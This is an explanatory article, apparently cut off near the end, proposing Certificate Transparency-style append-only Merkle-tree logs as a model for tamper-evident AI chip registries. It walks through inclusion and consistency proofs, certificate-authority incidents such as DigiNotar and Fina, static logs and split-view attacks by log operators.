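# Certificate Transparency and append-only logs as a model for AI chip registries

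## What a chip registry records and how a tamper-evident log works

A chip registry, or compute registry, is a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and, in some versions, where they are. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, used to train and run AI models. Developers of the largest models use thousands of them at once. Researchers have proposed chip registries since at least 2023, chiefly to help governments enforce export controls or verify an agreement to limit AI development. Whoever keeps such a record can falsify it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, addresses a similar weakness with an append-only log, a list to which entries can be added but not changed or removed without detection. The same kind of log could hold chip records.

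### What goes into a registry, and who wants one

A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk set out the basic idea of a chip registry. Fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced AI chips at the time, and the makers already marked each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. A registry would list each chip's number and owner, be updated at every sale, and track damaged and retired chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described a version in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger. Auditors could then search the ledger for diversion, meaning chips that ended up with someone other than the declared buyer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would instead have chip owners and data-centre operators register their chips and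 the chips' locations with a central regulator. It rates such a registry as highly feasible and estimates that setting it up would take less than a year.

Governments want a registry because they have no count of AI chips. Around the end of May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued guidance to stop Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China from buying advanced AI chips without a licence. Nobody knew how many chips had already gone out this way, though one source guessed hundreds of thousands (South China Morning Post, cited in Tom's Hardware, *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*, 2026). *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to identify stockpiles of AI chips, at home and abroad, before the hardware becomes too difficult to track. A registry would also help against a developer who spreads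 a large training run over many small sites to escape notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that spreading the work wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total and would find it hard to evade a registry that covers a large fraction of the world's chips.

Governments already receive parts of this record. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent need no licence if someone files monthly reports on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the export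 classification, the product name and stock code, the processing performance, the quantity and the date. Serial numbers are not on the list. An official can learn from such a report that 400 processors of a certain model went to Malaysia in March, but not which 400, so a chip that later turns up in another country can't be matched to a particular report. Malaysia's form, in the *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* from MITI, the trade ministry, likewise requires applicants to give the model, maker, country of origin, intended use and number of units.

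A full registry would track each chip from fabrication to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this practice with nuclear material accounting.

### The custodian's power over the record

Asterisk described a government agency as the most plausible custodian of these records and listed an international agency, an industry association and an independent watchdog as alternatives. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one central, "tamper-proof" registry. Any of these custodians could have a motive to alter an entry. A government might want to keep its own military programme's chips off the list, and a vendor might want to backdate a sale to before the rule that restricted it. Under the US rule of November 2026, for instance, a seller's duties depend on whether the transaction came before or after the effective date.

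In an ordinary database, the custodian can change a field in seconds. Outsiders who query the registry later see the new value and have nothing to compare it with. The custodian may assure them that the system is tamper-proof, but they have reason to doubt the custodian.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* treats this as a general problem of record-keeping. It describes an untrusted logger, clients who submit events to it, and auditors who challenge it. The logger must be able to use hashes to prove that any given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the versions auditors saw earlier.

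### Hashes and the tree

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a word or an archive. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a dishonest record-keeper who hands over the hash of a file today cannot deliver a different file tomorrow without being detected, because the recipient will hash the file that arrives and compare. A hash function can become insecure over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had demonstrated a practical way to produce two inputs with the same hash, so a registry meant to last for decades needs a plan for replacing its hash function.

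A custodian can commit to a whole registry with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that condenses any number of entries into one short value. This lets anyone check a single chip without downloading and hashing the whole registry, which would be necessary if the custodian had hashed it as one long file.

| Record | Chip | Holder | Site | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K-001 | Alder Cloud | Oslo | 3 March |
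| 2 | K-002 | Alder Cloud | Oslo | 3 March |
| 3 | K-003 | Birch Labs | Singapore | 3 March |
| 4 | K-004 | Birch Labs | Singapore | 3 March |
| 5 | K-005 | Cedar Systems | Johor | 10 March |
| 6 | K-006 | Cedar Systems | Johor | 10 March |
| 7 | K-007 | Alder Cloud | Bergen | 10 March |
| 8 | K-008 | Birch Labs | Singapore | 10 March |

The log operator, the organisation that runs the log, hashes each record separately, which gives H(1) to H(8). It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H(1) and H(2) together give H(1-2). It repeats this step twice, which leaves a single value, H(1-8).

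```
                         H(1-8)
                 /                   \
            H(1-4)                   H(5-8)
           /      \                 /      \
       H(1-2)    H(3-4)         H(5-6)    H(7-8)
       /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     H(1) H(2) H(3) H(4)      H(5) H(6) H(7) H(8)
```

The operator adds the date and the number of records to the top value, then signs the result with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the operator can produce. The signed result is called the tree head. It commits the operator to the content and order of all eight records at that moment.

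Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification of the newer version of the protocol, define the top value for any number of entries. Write MTH for the Merkle tree hash of a list D, and || for joining two strings of data. For a list with a single entry d,

MTH = HASH(0x00 || d).

For a list of n entries, with n greater than 1, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. Then

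MTH(D[0:n]) = HASH(0x01 || MTH(D[0:k]) || MTH(D[k:n])).

With eight records, k is 4, and the list splits into two halves of four, each of which splits again. With seven records, k is also 4, but the right side has three records. The number of records alone determines how the list splits. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 keep the hash of a record distinct from the hash of a pair, so nobody can pass off two joined hashes as a record.

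### Proving that one record is in the log

Suppose Birch Labs wants to know whether K-003 is in the registry under its name. It has its own copy of record 3 and the tree head of 10 March. The operator sends it three hashes: H(4), H(1-2) and H(5-8). Birch Labs hashes record 3 to get H(3), and then works upwards:

- H(3) with H(4) gives H(3-4);
- H(1-2) with H(3-4) gives H(1-4);
- H(1-4) with H(5-8) gives H(1-8).

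If the result equals the top value in the signed tree head, record 3 is in the log. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. At each step the operator supplied the one neighbouring hash that Birch Labs could not compute for itself, and Birch Labs never saw another company's record. The operator cannot invent neighbouring hashes that make a false record produce the signed top value, because it would have to find different inputs with the same hash.

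Suppose that in April the operator edits record 3, changing the holder of K-003 from Birch Labs to Cedar Systems. This changes H(3), H(3-4), H(1-4) and H(1-8), but not the other eleven hashes in the tree. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* shows the same effect in a tree of four records. If the operator keeps the tree head of 10 March and serves the edited record, anyone who recomputes the hashes from that record upwards will get a top value that does not match the tree head. If the operator signs a new tree head for the altered eight records, there will be two signed tree heads for a log of the same size with different top values. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* notes that an operator cannot disavow such a signed inconsistency except by claiming that someone has compromised it entirely.

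This works only if someone outside the registry kept the tree head of 10 March. If nobody did, the operator can rebuild the tree from the edited records and sign it with the old date, and no calculation will reveal the change. A tree head takes little space to store because it contains only a hash, a date, the number of entries and a signature. It will show that the log changed, but recovering the erased entry requires a copy of the record itself.

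An operator who finds an honest mistake in record 3 leaves that record unchanged and adds a new one that corrects it, so readers can see both the mistake and the date of the correction.

### Proving that the log only grew

A registry's tree head changes daily as the registry does. An outsider who holds an old tree head needs to know that the new one covers the same old records plus some additions, and the operator shows this with a consistency proof. On 3 March the example registry had four records, and its top value was H(1-4). A week later it had eight, and the top value was H(1-8). The operator's proof is a single hash, H(5-8). The outsider hashes its saved H(1-4) together with H(5-8) and checks that the result is H(1-8). If it is, the first four records are still there, unaltered and in their old order.

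The proof is short because four is a power of two, so the old top value appears unchanged inside the new tree. Other sizes need a slightly longer proof. If the outsider's tree head dated from when the log held three records, its top value would be the hash of H(1-2) joined with H(3), which appears nowhere in the tree of eight. The operator would then send H(3), H(4), H(1-2) and H(5-8). The outsider would rebuild the old top value from H(1-2) and H(3), and the new one from all four hashes. Because both calculations use the same H(1-2) and H(3), the old records must be the same in both trees. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log of n records never needs more than log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one.

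A reader's software repeats this check whenever it fetches a newer tree head, and replaces its old tree head only if the check succeeds. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes this routine and has the software "fail loudly" if the check fails. A dishonest operator could still prepare two versions of the log and show each reader only one, called a split view. Laurie and colleagues warn that such an operator can get around the checks in their specification, which leaves remedies out of its scope.

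Proofs stay small as the registry grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree and one hash to the longest inclusion proof. A registry of ten million chips needs 24 levels, since 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. An inclusion proof therefore needs at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 25, or 800 bytes. The full registry would be 2 gigabytes, at a guess of 200 bytes per record.

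Some questions require the full registry. Google's description of these data structures distinguishes checks that every client can perform from full audits, which require downloading the entire dataset and would be left to a small number of dedicated auditors. Birch Labs can confirm with 96 bytes that record 3 is in the log. But to learn that no later record transfers K-003 to somebody else, it has to read the later records or rely on a monitor, a party that reads a log's entries and looks for ones that should not be there. A consistency proof would not help, because if the operator appended a false record 9 moving K-003 to Cedar Systems, the log would have grown in the permitted way and every proof would still verify.

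### How the log differs from a database and from a blockchain

Many databases keep an audit trail, a second table of who changed what and when. The trail helps against careless mistakes, but an administrator with enough access can edit it too. Crosby and Wallach observe in their slides that commercial products address this with "write only" hardware, whose security depends on the hardware working correctly, whereas their logger has to prove its behaviour to others. A transparency log may still run on ordinary software, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* suggests keeping the records and the hashes in two database tables. The log differs from an audit trail because outsiders hold copies of its tree heads. A blockchain also chains its entries together with hashes, but many parties must agree on each new entry, usually by an elaborate and sometimes costly procedure, so no single operator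 decides what goes in. In a transparency log, one operator writes all the records, numbering them in a single sequence, and outsiders have to catch any cheating. This makes the log simpler to run, but it leaves the operator free to refuse an entry or attempt a split view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to serialise chips on a blockchain for a global supply registry. Shared control over writing would matter most to states that could not agree on an operator, but it would not help establish that a chip is where its owner reported it.

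### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

A registry can lack integrity, completeness, or accuracy. Integrity means that nobody has altered the records since they were entered. Completeness means that the registry contains every chip and transfer that it should. Accuracy means that each entry correctly describes the physical chip it names. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, as three chips from the example show.

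Record 7 places chip K-007 in Bergen because of a typing error, but the chip has been in Oslo all along. A clerk, meaning to fix the mistake, overwrites "Bergen" with "Oslo". The entry is now accurate and nothing is missing from the registry, but the log's integrity has failed. Anyone who kept the tree head of 10 March can detect the change, just as they could detect a forgery.

The log fails on completeness because nobody reported K-009, a chip that the factory made and sold in the same month. All eight records are unaltered, and we assume they are true. Inclusion and consistency proofs cannot reveal the omission because they check only what somebody put into the log.

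The record for chip K-005 fails on accuracy. Cedar Systems owns the chip and registered it on time, listing Johor as the site, but had it sent directly to a warehouse in another country. No sale is missing from the registry, and the operator has never altered the record. The inclusion proof for record 5 verifies, but it proves only that the log contains Cedar Systems' false statement.

Crosby and Wallach's threat model assumes that the clients who submit events are honest and that only the logger might act against them. In a chip registry, the sellers and owners who submit entries include the people with the strongest reasons to lie, so completeness and accuracy need support from outside the log. The registry has a fairly good chance of being complete for new chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that advanced chips are so hard to manufacture that a secret factory for untracked "ghost chips"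 is unlikely to come near the state of the art. They also doubt that existing factories would under-report, and suggest putting instruments on production equipment or scrutinizing purchases of chipmaking materials to catch any that did. These measures do not cover chips sold before the registry opened. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that training methods which combine different kinds of hardware would let an evader add older, unregistered chips to registered ones and push a training run over a legal threshold without the regulator's knowledge.

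A registry's accuracy depends on matching each record to a physical chip. Sastry and colleagues mention physically unclonable functions, which fingerprint an individual device and make tampering harder. They also mention a cheaper method, the end-user checks used in export control, in which someone verifies that the chips are still with their last reported user. In 2024 they considered it an open question how to give each chip a physical identifier at reasonable cost without harming the chip.

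## Certificate Transparency: public logs of website certificates

### Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar attack

A website certificate is a file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue and sign these files. Before signing, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to add a random value to the domain's public address records, as transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes. When somebody visits the site, the server sends its certificate and the browser verifies the signature. If the signature leads back to an authority on the browser's built-in list, called a root store, the browser treats the server as genuine and sets up an encrypted connection.

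Any authority on that list can issue a certificate for any website. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and operates certificate logs, likens this to "a castle with 150 doors". Even if a bank chooses a careful authority, a careless one could still issue a false certificate for the bank's website. An attacker who gets that certificate and can intercept a customer's traffic can pose as the bank without the customer's browser showing anything wrong.

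In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). One certificate covered every address under google.com, and the attackers used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google caught the forgery through certificate pinning, in which software stores in advance which keys or authorities a site uses. Cloudflare notes that pinning doesn't scale to the whole web, and a site without it would have had no comparable warning.

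A team at Google developed Certificate Transparency in 2013 in response to attacks such as the one on DigiNotar. Laurie and colleagues describe the aim as ensuring that interested parties, above all the owners of the domains named in certificates, can detect a false certificate. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing one.

### From application to browser

Suppose Alder Cloud, one of the fictional companies in the chip registry above, wants a certificate for alder.example. It generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to an authority, which checks that Alder Cloud controls the domain. The authority then prepares a pre-certificate, which holds everything the final certificate will hold, plus a marker called a poison extension that makes browsers refuse it. The pre-certificate is needed, transparency.dev explains, because the final certificate must contain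 evidence that the authority has submitted it to the logs, but a log operator can't provide that evidence until it has received the certificate.

The authority sends the pre-certificate to several logs. Anyone may submit entries, but Laurie and colleagues require each one to come with a chain of signatures leading to an authority that the log accepts. The chain keeps people from flooding the log with junk and shows who issued each certificate.

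Each log's server replies at once with a signed certificate timestamp, the operator's dated promise to add the entry within a fixed period. This period, called the maximum merge delay, is usually 24 hours. It gives the operator time to repair a fault and lets the authority issue the certificate without waiting for the log to update. Within that time, the operator adds the new entries to its Merkle tree and signs a new tree head.

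The authority copies the promises into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to Alder Cloud. Alder Cloud installs it as it would have installed any certificate before 2013, with no new server software, because the promises are in the certificate itself.

When a visitor opens alder.example in Chrome, the browser verifies the authority's signature and then looks for the log promises. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* asks for promises from two different logs if the certificate lasts 180 days or less, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two separate operators must have made them, and the logs must be on a list that Google publishes daily. (Who should decide which logs belong on such a list is a question for a later section.)

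Chrome checks the signatures on these promises without contacting the log or asking for an inclusion proof. A certificate can therefore work for up to a day before its entry becomes visible. An operator could also break its promise by never adding the entry, which is called omission. Anyone who has saved the signed promise can request an inclusion proof later. If the operator can't provide one, the signed promise is evidence that it misbehaved.

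In the last step, monitors download new entries from all the logs, check that each log has only grown, and search for domains their clients have asked them to watch. Alder Cloud might subscribe to a monitor and receive a message whenever a certificate for alder.example appears. The monitor can't distinguish a forgery from a routine renewal, since both are validly signed certificates for the same name, so Alder Cloud has to compare the message with its own orders. If it finds a certificate it did not request, it can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority. Laurie and colleagues leave this response outside the protocol.

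### Why certificate authorities log their certificates

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Laurie and colleagues planned for browsers to do this eventually, "effectively forcing" authorities to log everything. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, the company first introduced the requirement in 2015 for extended validation certificates, for which the authority also verifies the organisation's legal identity. Chrome 68 began enforcing it on 24 July 2018 for ordinary certificates issued after 30 April that year, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a notice from the US General Services Administration.

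Under Chrome's transparency policy, unlogged certificates "simply fail to validate" in the browser, but issuing one is not treated as misconduct by the certificate authority. Safari and Firefox check for logging too. An authority could still keep its certificates secret, but Chrome users would get an error when they tried to open its customers' websites, so those customers would buy their certificates elsewhere.

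The outcome of an attack using a false certificate for alder.example depends on whether the certificate is in the logs and whether the victim's software checks for log promises.

| False certificate | Victim's software | Does the software accept it? | Can Alder Cloud find it in the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Checks for promises | Yes | Yes, usually within a day |
| Not logged | Checks for promises | No | No |
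| Logged | Does not check | Yes | Yes, usually within a day |
| Not logged | Does not check | Yes | No |

The last row is the dangerous case, and it covers much of the software in use. Most programs that look up internet addresses do not require log promises. Even Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days, so that an outdated copy doesn't reject certificates from logs missing from its list. Administrators can also turn the check off, as GSA told federal agencies to do on government devices for intranet sites whose certificates the new rule would have blocked.

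Chips have no obvious equivalent of the browser. A website certificate is useless until other people's software accepts it, but a chip computes equally well whether or not it is logged. A chip registry with a log but no way to refuse unlogged chips would depend on owners choosing to report, or on a law and inspectors to enforce it. Customs offices, cloud customers or the manufacturer's repair service could refuse unlogged chips, but each sees a chip only on certain occasions, while a browser checks a certificate at every new connection.

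### Symantec and the withdrawal of trust

In 2015, log entries revealed that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had improperly issued certificates, including one for google.com that Google had not requested. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, two years before it applied the same rule to other authorities. After more improperly issued certificates came to light, browser makers decided in 2017 to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates.

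Symantec's size would have made it hard to punish on suspicion alone, because withdrawing trust forces many innocent websites to replace their certificates. The log entries carried Symantec's signatures, so it could not plausibly deny having issued the certificates. Detection was also easier because Google owned the affected domain and read the logs, and Google made a browser that could enforce the penalty. By contrast, the owner of a stolen chip who found a false transfer in a registry would probably have to persuade somebody else to act on it.

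### Fina and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. That address belongs to Cloudflare's public resolver, which millions of devices use to turn domain names into numerical addresses. A false certificate for it could help an attacker read a user's lookups or send the user to the wrong site. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates' contents fit this account, since they also listed names such as test1.hr and ssltest5, most of them unregistered, and the example Cloudflare published named a fictional company, TEST D.D.

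Fina recorded the certificates in public logs, but nobody reported them publicly until 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued, when someone posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within 35 minutes of issuing them and another four after 19 to 42 days, so its staff had apparently noticed at least some of the mistakes but had not prevented further ones. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message to a public mailing list on 3 September, identified three certificates that were still valid, the oldest dating from 24 May.

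Microsoft was the only major browser maker whose root store included Fina by default; those of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. An EU trust service also included it. An attacker would have needed a victim whose software relied on a list that included Fina, the private key for one of the certificates, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Fina said that the keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, but it acknowledged that it can't reliably see interception between a user and its servers.

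Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find the certificates, since it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to certificates for their domains. It admitted to three failures in its own monitoring. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were not good enough, and it manages so many names that staff could not keep up with manual review of new certificates. It also had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's channel for security flaws, on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports. The company began investigating only after it saw a message on a public mailing list.

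Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 UTC on 3 September, Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by 06:33 the next morning. Other readers of the mailing list searched the logs, which had been public all along, for more of Fina's certificates. Within about a day they had found one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, along with certificates for private network addresses and for names containing spaces.

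The logs kept the evidence intact for a year and a half, but Fina could have left the certificates out of them. Most address-lookup software on devices that trusted Fina would have accepted the certificates without any log promises. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" for this reason.

A chip registry would have the same problem with volume. A cloud company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips would get a stream of transfer notices, nearly all of them legitimate, and its staff would soon stop reading them. The company would need software that compares each entry with its own purchase and sales records and raises an alert only when the two disagree. Smaller owners might not have usable records, or might not be interested in checking.

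### Chrome's logging rule of 2026

In February 2026 Google made logging an obligation for certificate authorities themselves. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required every authority in Chrome's root store to record each pre-certificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the corresponding certificate. The policy recommends but does not require logging the final certificate within 24 hours. An authority that breaks the rule must explain the violation in a public incident report and can be removed from the root store.

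The new rule applies alongside the browser's own check. An authority can meet its obligation by using one log, but a certificate with a promise from only one log still fails in Chrome. The rule mainly affects certificates not intended for browsers, such as those for internal servers. Some organisations had kept these out of the logs because an entry makes the server's name public. DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging on 1 June 2026.

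The rule has gaps. Read literally, an authority that signed a final certificate without first making a pre-certificate would disregard only the recommendation. The rule also doesn't apply to authorities outside Chrome's root store, and Fina was one of these. Cloudflare urged the managers of any root store that includes Fina to consider requiring all their authorities to log the certificates they issue.

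### Static logs and what a log costs

The logs have had to grow with the web. Cloudflare counted over 17 billion certificates that authorities had recorded since 2013. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that offers free certificates, now issues more in a day than existed in total in 2013. RFC 6962, the original Certificate Transparency specification, was published that year.

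Let's Encrypt was spending close to a million dollars a year on cloud services for its logs of the older type. Most of the expense came from keeping entries in a relational database, which had to answer each reader's request individually. Each six-month section of the logs took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and monitors that tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the database. Limiting their download speed kept the log running but slowed the search for false certificates.

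The older logs were also easy to disqualify. Cloudflare reports that a single flipped bit, from a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, has caused a log to produce incorrect results and lose its approval. Chrome requires 99 per cent uptime over 90 days. Cloudflare's logs went down for a prolonged period in November 2023 when a data centre lost power. A log that takes in certificates faster than it can add them to the tree may also exceed the merge delay and break promises it has already signed. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates in September 2025. Ristić worries that logging has become a bottleneck, since an authority that can't get enough promises can't issue certificates that browsers will accept.

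In a static log, a design the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, the operator still uses a Merkle tree but publishes it as ordinary files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or 256 certificates. A finished tile never changes, so the operator can put it in cheap file storage and let any number of intermediate servers keep copies. Readers fetch the tiles they need and assemble the proofs themselves.

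Most static logs also eliminate the merge delay. The server holds a submission for about a second while it adds the entry to the tree, and only then returns the promise, along with the entry's position in the log. This leaves no promised entries that the operator might fail to add. Chrome allows static logs a merge delay of at most one minute, according to Google's announcement *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025).

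Static logs cost far less to run. Ristić cites Valsorda's figure of about $10,000 a year for Tuscolo, the first static log. Let's Encrypt's figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers all its older logs and their heavy traffic, but the gap is wide enough that small organisations have begun to take part. Ristić names IPng Networks as the first independent one. A chip registry would cost even less to store. The 2 gigabytes estimated above for ten million chips is less than a thousandth the size of one of Let's Encrypt's six-month sections, so a university or a small state could afford to run a log or keep a full copy of one.

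Let's Encrypt announced in 2025 that it would stop adding entries to its older logs on 30 November of that year and shut them down on 28 February 2026. Google was more cautious. It accepted applications for static logs from April 2025, but at first it required every certificate to carry at least one promise from a log of the older type. The new software might fail under load, and a monitor that could read only the older format would have missed any certificate recorded solely in static logs. *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025. By then, Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, and the operators of many major monitors had said their monitors could read them. Chrome's current policy no longer contains the requirement.

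### Merkle Tree Certificates

The next change is a response to quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures that certificates rely on. Signatures that resist such attacks are much larger. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, a new standard, takes 2,420. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, point out that a certificate with two log promises needs at least three signatures, one from the authority and one from each log. Three ML-DSA-44 signatures would take 7,260 bytes at the start of each connection.

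Their draft standard saves space by merging issuance with logging. The authority keeps a log of its own and issues a certificate for alder.example as follows:

1. It checks that Alder Cloud controls the domain, as before.
2. It appends an entry with the domain name and a hash of Alder Cloud's public key to its log.
3. It signs a tree value that covers a whole batch of new entries.
4. It submits the log to outside witnesses, which the draft calls cosigners. Each confirms that the log has only grown since the last time it signed, and adds its own signature. Some also keep a full copy.
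5. It assembles the certificate from the entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

The browser checks the inclusion proof against the signed value to verify that the entry is already in the tree, whereas in the present system it has to accept an operator's promise that the entry will appear. An unlogged certificate can't exist in this design, because the inclusion proof is part of the certificate.

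A second version of the certificate omits these signatures. Periodically, the authority marks the current size of its log as a "landmark", and browsers download the matching tree values in the background, after checking the witnesses' signatures on them. A site whose entry is covered by a landmark then needs to send only its entry and the inclusion proof. Chopra and Rathi (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core*, put the proof at about 736 bytes. That is 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, enough for a tree of about eight million certificates. A browser that has not downloaded the latest landmarks gets the longer version with signatures.

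Today, one company usually issues a certificate and others log it. Under the new design, the authority writes its own log, and the witnesses, along with monitors who read the entries, protect outsiders. A chip registry would probably be closer to the new design, with one custodian deciding what to record and running the log. It could also borrow the idea that the entry makes the transaction valid. If the law recognised a sale of chips only once it was in the log, buyers would have reason to insist on an entry before paying. A smuggler's customers would have no such reason, because they want the hardware and don't need legal title.

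Built-in logging does not make entries true. The witnesses check how the log grows, not whether a domain's owner agreed to a certificate, so Fina could have issued its twelve certificates under this system too, and someone would still have had to notice them. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) raises the possibility of publishing the evidence that an applicant controlled the domain, so that anyone could repeat the authority's check. This is feasible for domains because the evidence is digital, but nobody can download the evidence that a chip is in a particular building.

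Merkle Tree Certificates are still being trialled. In February 2026 Google was testing them with Cloudflare on real internet traffic, backing each one with a conventional certificate in case of failure. Google planned to invite established log operators to help start public issuance in the first quarter of 2027, and to settle the requirements for other certificate authorities in time for a further phase in the third quarter. ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, aims to have a test environment in late 2026 and a production service in 2027, according to its *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt*.

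## When the log operator is the one who cheats

Certificate Transparency lets outsiders check on certificate authorities, but it depends on log operators, who can cheat too. An operator can omit certificates it promised to log, or present a split view by showing different versions of the log to different readers. Anyone who steals its signing key can do the same. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because their protocol does not stop split views. Engineers have tried to reduce the need for that trust by auditing the operators' promises, having readers compare tree heads, and adding witnesses.

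### Omission

Suppose a corrupt certificate authority wants to forge a certificate for alder.example, and the operators of two logs are willing to help.

1. The authority submits a pre-certificate for the forgery to both logs.
2. Each operator signs a promise to add the entry within 24 hours, then never adds it.
3. The authority puts both promises into the final certificate and hands it to an attacker, who intercepts a customer's connection to the site.
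4. The customer's browser verifies the signatures on the promises and accepts the certificate.
5. Alder Cloud's monitor downloads both logs and finds nothing that Alder Cloud did not order.

The monitor's checks all succeed because both logs have only grown and their tree heads match their entries. The only evidence of cheating is the pair of signed promises in the customer's browser, and the browser does not request inclusion proofs.

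In a chip registry, the operator's promise to log a transfer would be a signed receipt. Birch Labs might sell chip K-003 to Cedar Systems and get a receipt from the operator, who then leaves the transfer out of the log. An honest Cedar Systems would look for the entry and complain when it didn't find one. If Cedar Systems wanted the chip hidden, it would keep quiet, and so would Birch Labs. On the web, the victim's browser holds the evidence of an omission, but in a chip registry the only parties with a receipt may be helping to hide the transfer.

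### Split view

An operator can also record an entry in one version of the log and leave it out of another. The example registry has eight records on 10 March, and its top value is H(1-8). A week later, the operator adds a different ninth record to each of two versions and signs a tree head for each version.

```
                   +-- record 9: K-003 moves to Cedar Systems    (shown to customs)
records 1 to 8  ---+
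                   +-- record 9: new chip K-010 registered       (shown to Birch Labs)
```

The customs office has kept the tree head of 10 March and asks for a consistency proof. The operator sends the hash of the transfer record. The office hashes it together with H(1-8) and gets the top value of its new tree head. Birch Labs does the same with the hash of the K-010 record and gets the top value of the tree head it received. Both checks succeed because both versions contain the first eight records unaltered. The following week, the operator extends each version separately, and the checks succeed again. A reader that compares new tree heads only with its own old ones can confirm that its version has never been rewritten, but not that other readers see the same version.

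The operator can't merge the two versions later, so it has to remember which version each reader has seen and keep serving that one indefinitely. If the customs office and Birch Labs compared tree heads even once, they would expose it. If their tree heads cover the same number of records, they will find two signed top values where there should be one. If the numbers differ, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, which it cannot produce.

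An operator could more simply stop showing one reader new entries. Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate monitor Cert Spotter, raised this possibility in a mailing-list thread, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026). A malicious operator can sign the old tree again with a new date, so that the log appears to the monitor to have no new entries. Ayer said that only gossip, an exchange of tree heads among readers, would help. Google offers a feed of tree heads, but he did not consider it reliable enough.

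### Whom the evidence can identify

Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, worked out which culprits the system can identify when something goes wrong. They wrote the protocol as formal rules and analyzed it with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Their attacker controls the network and can corrupt certificate authorities, log operators and monitors, but cannot break a signature or a hash. Earlier formal models had not covered corruption of all three roles.

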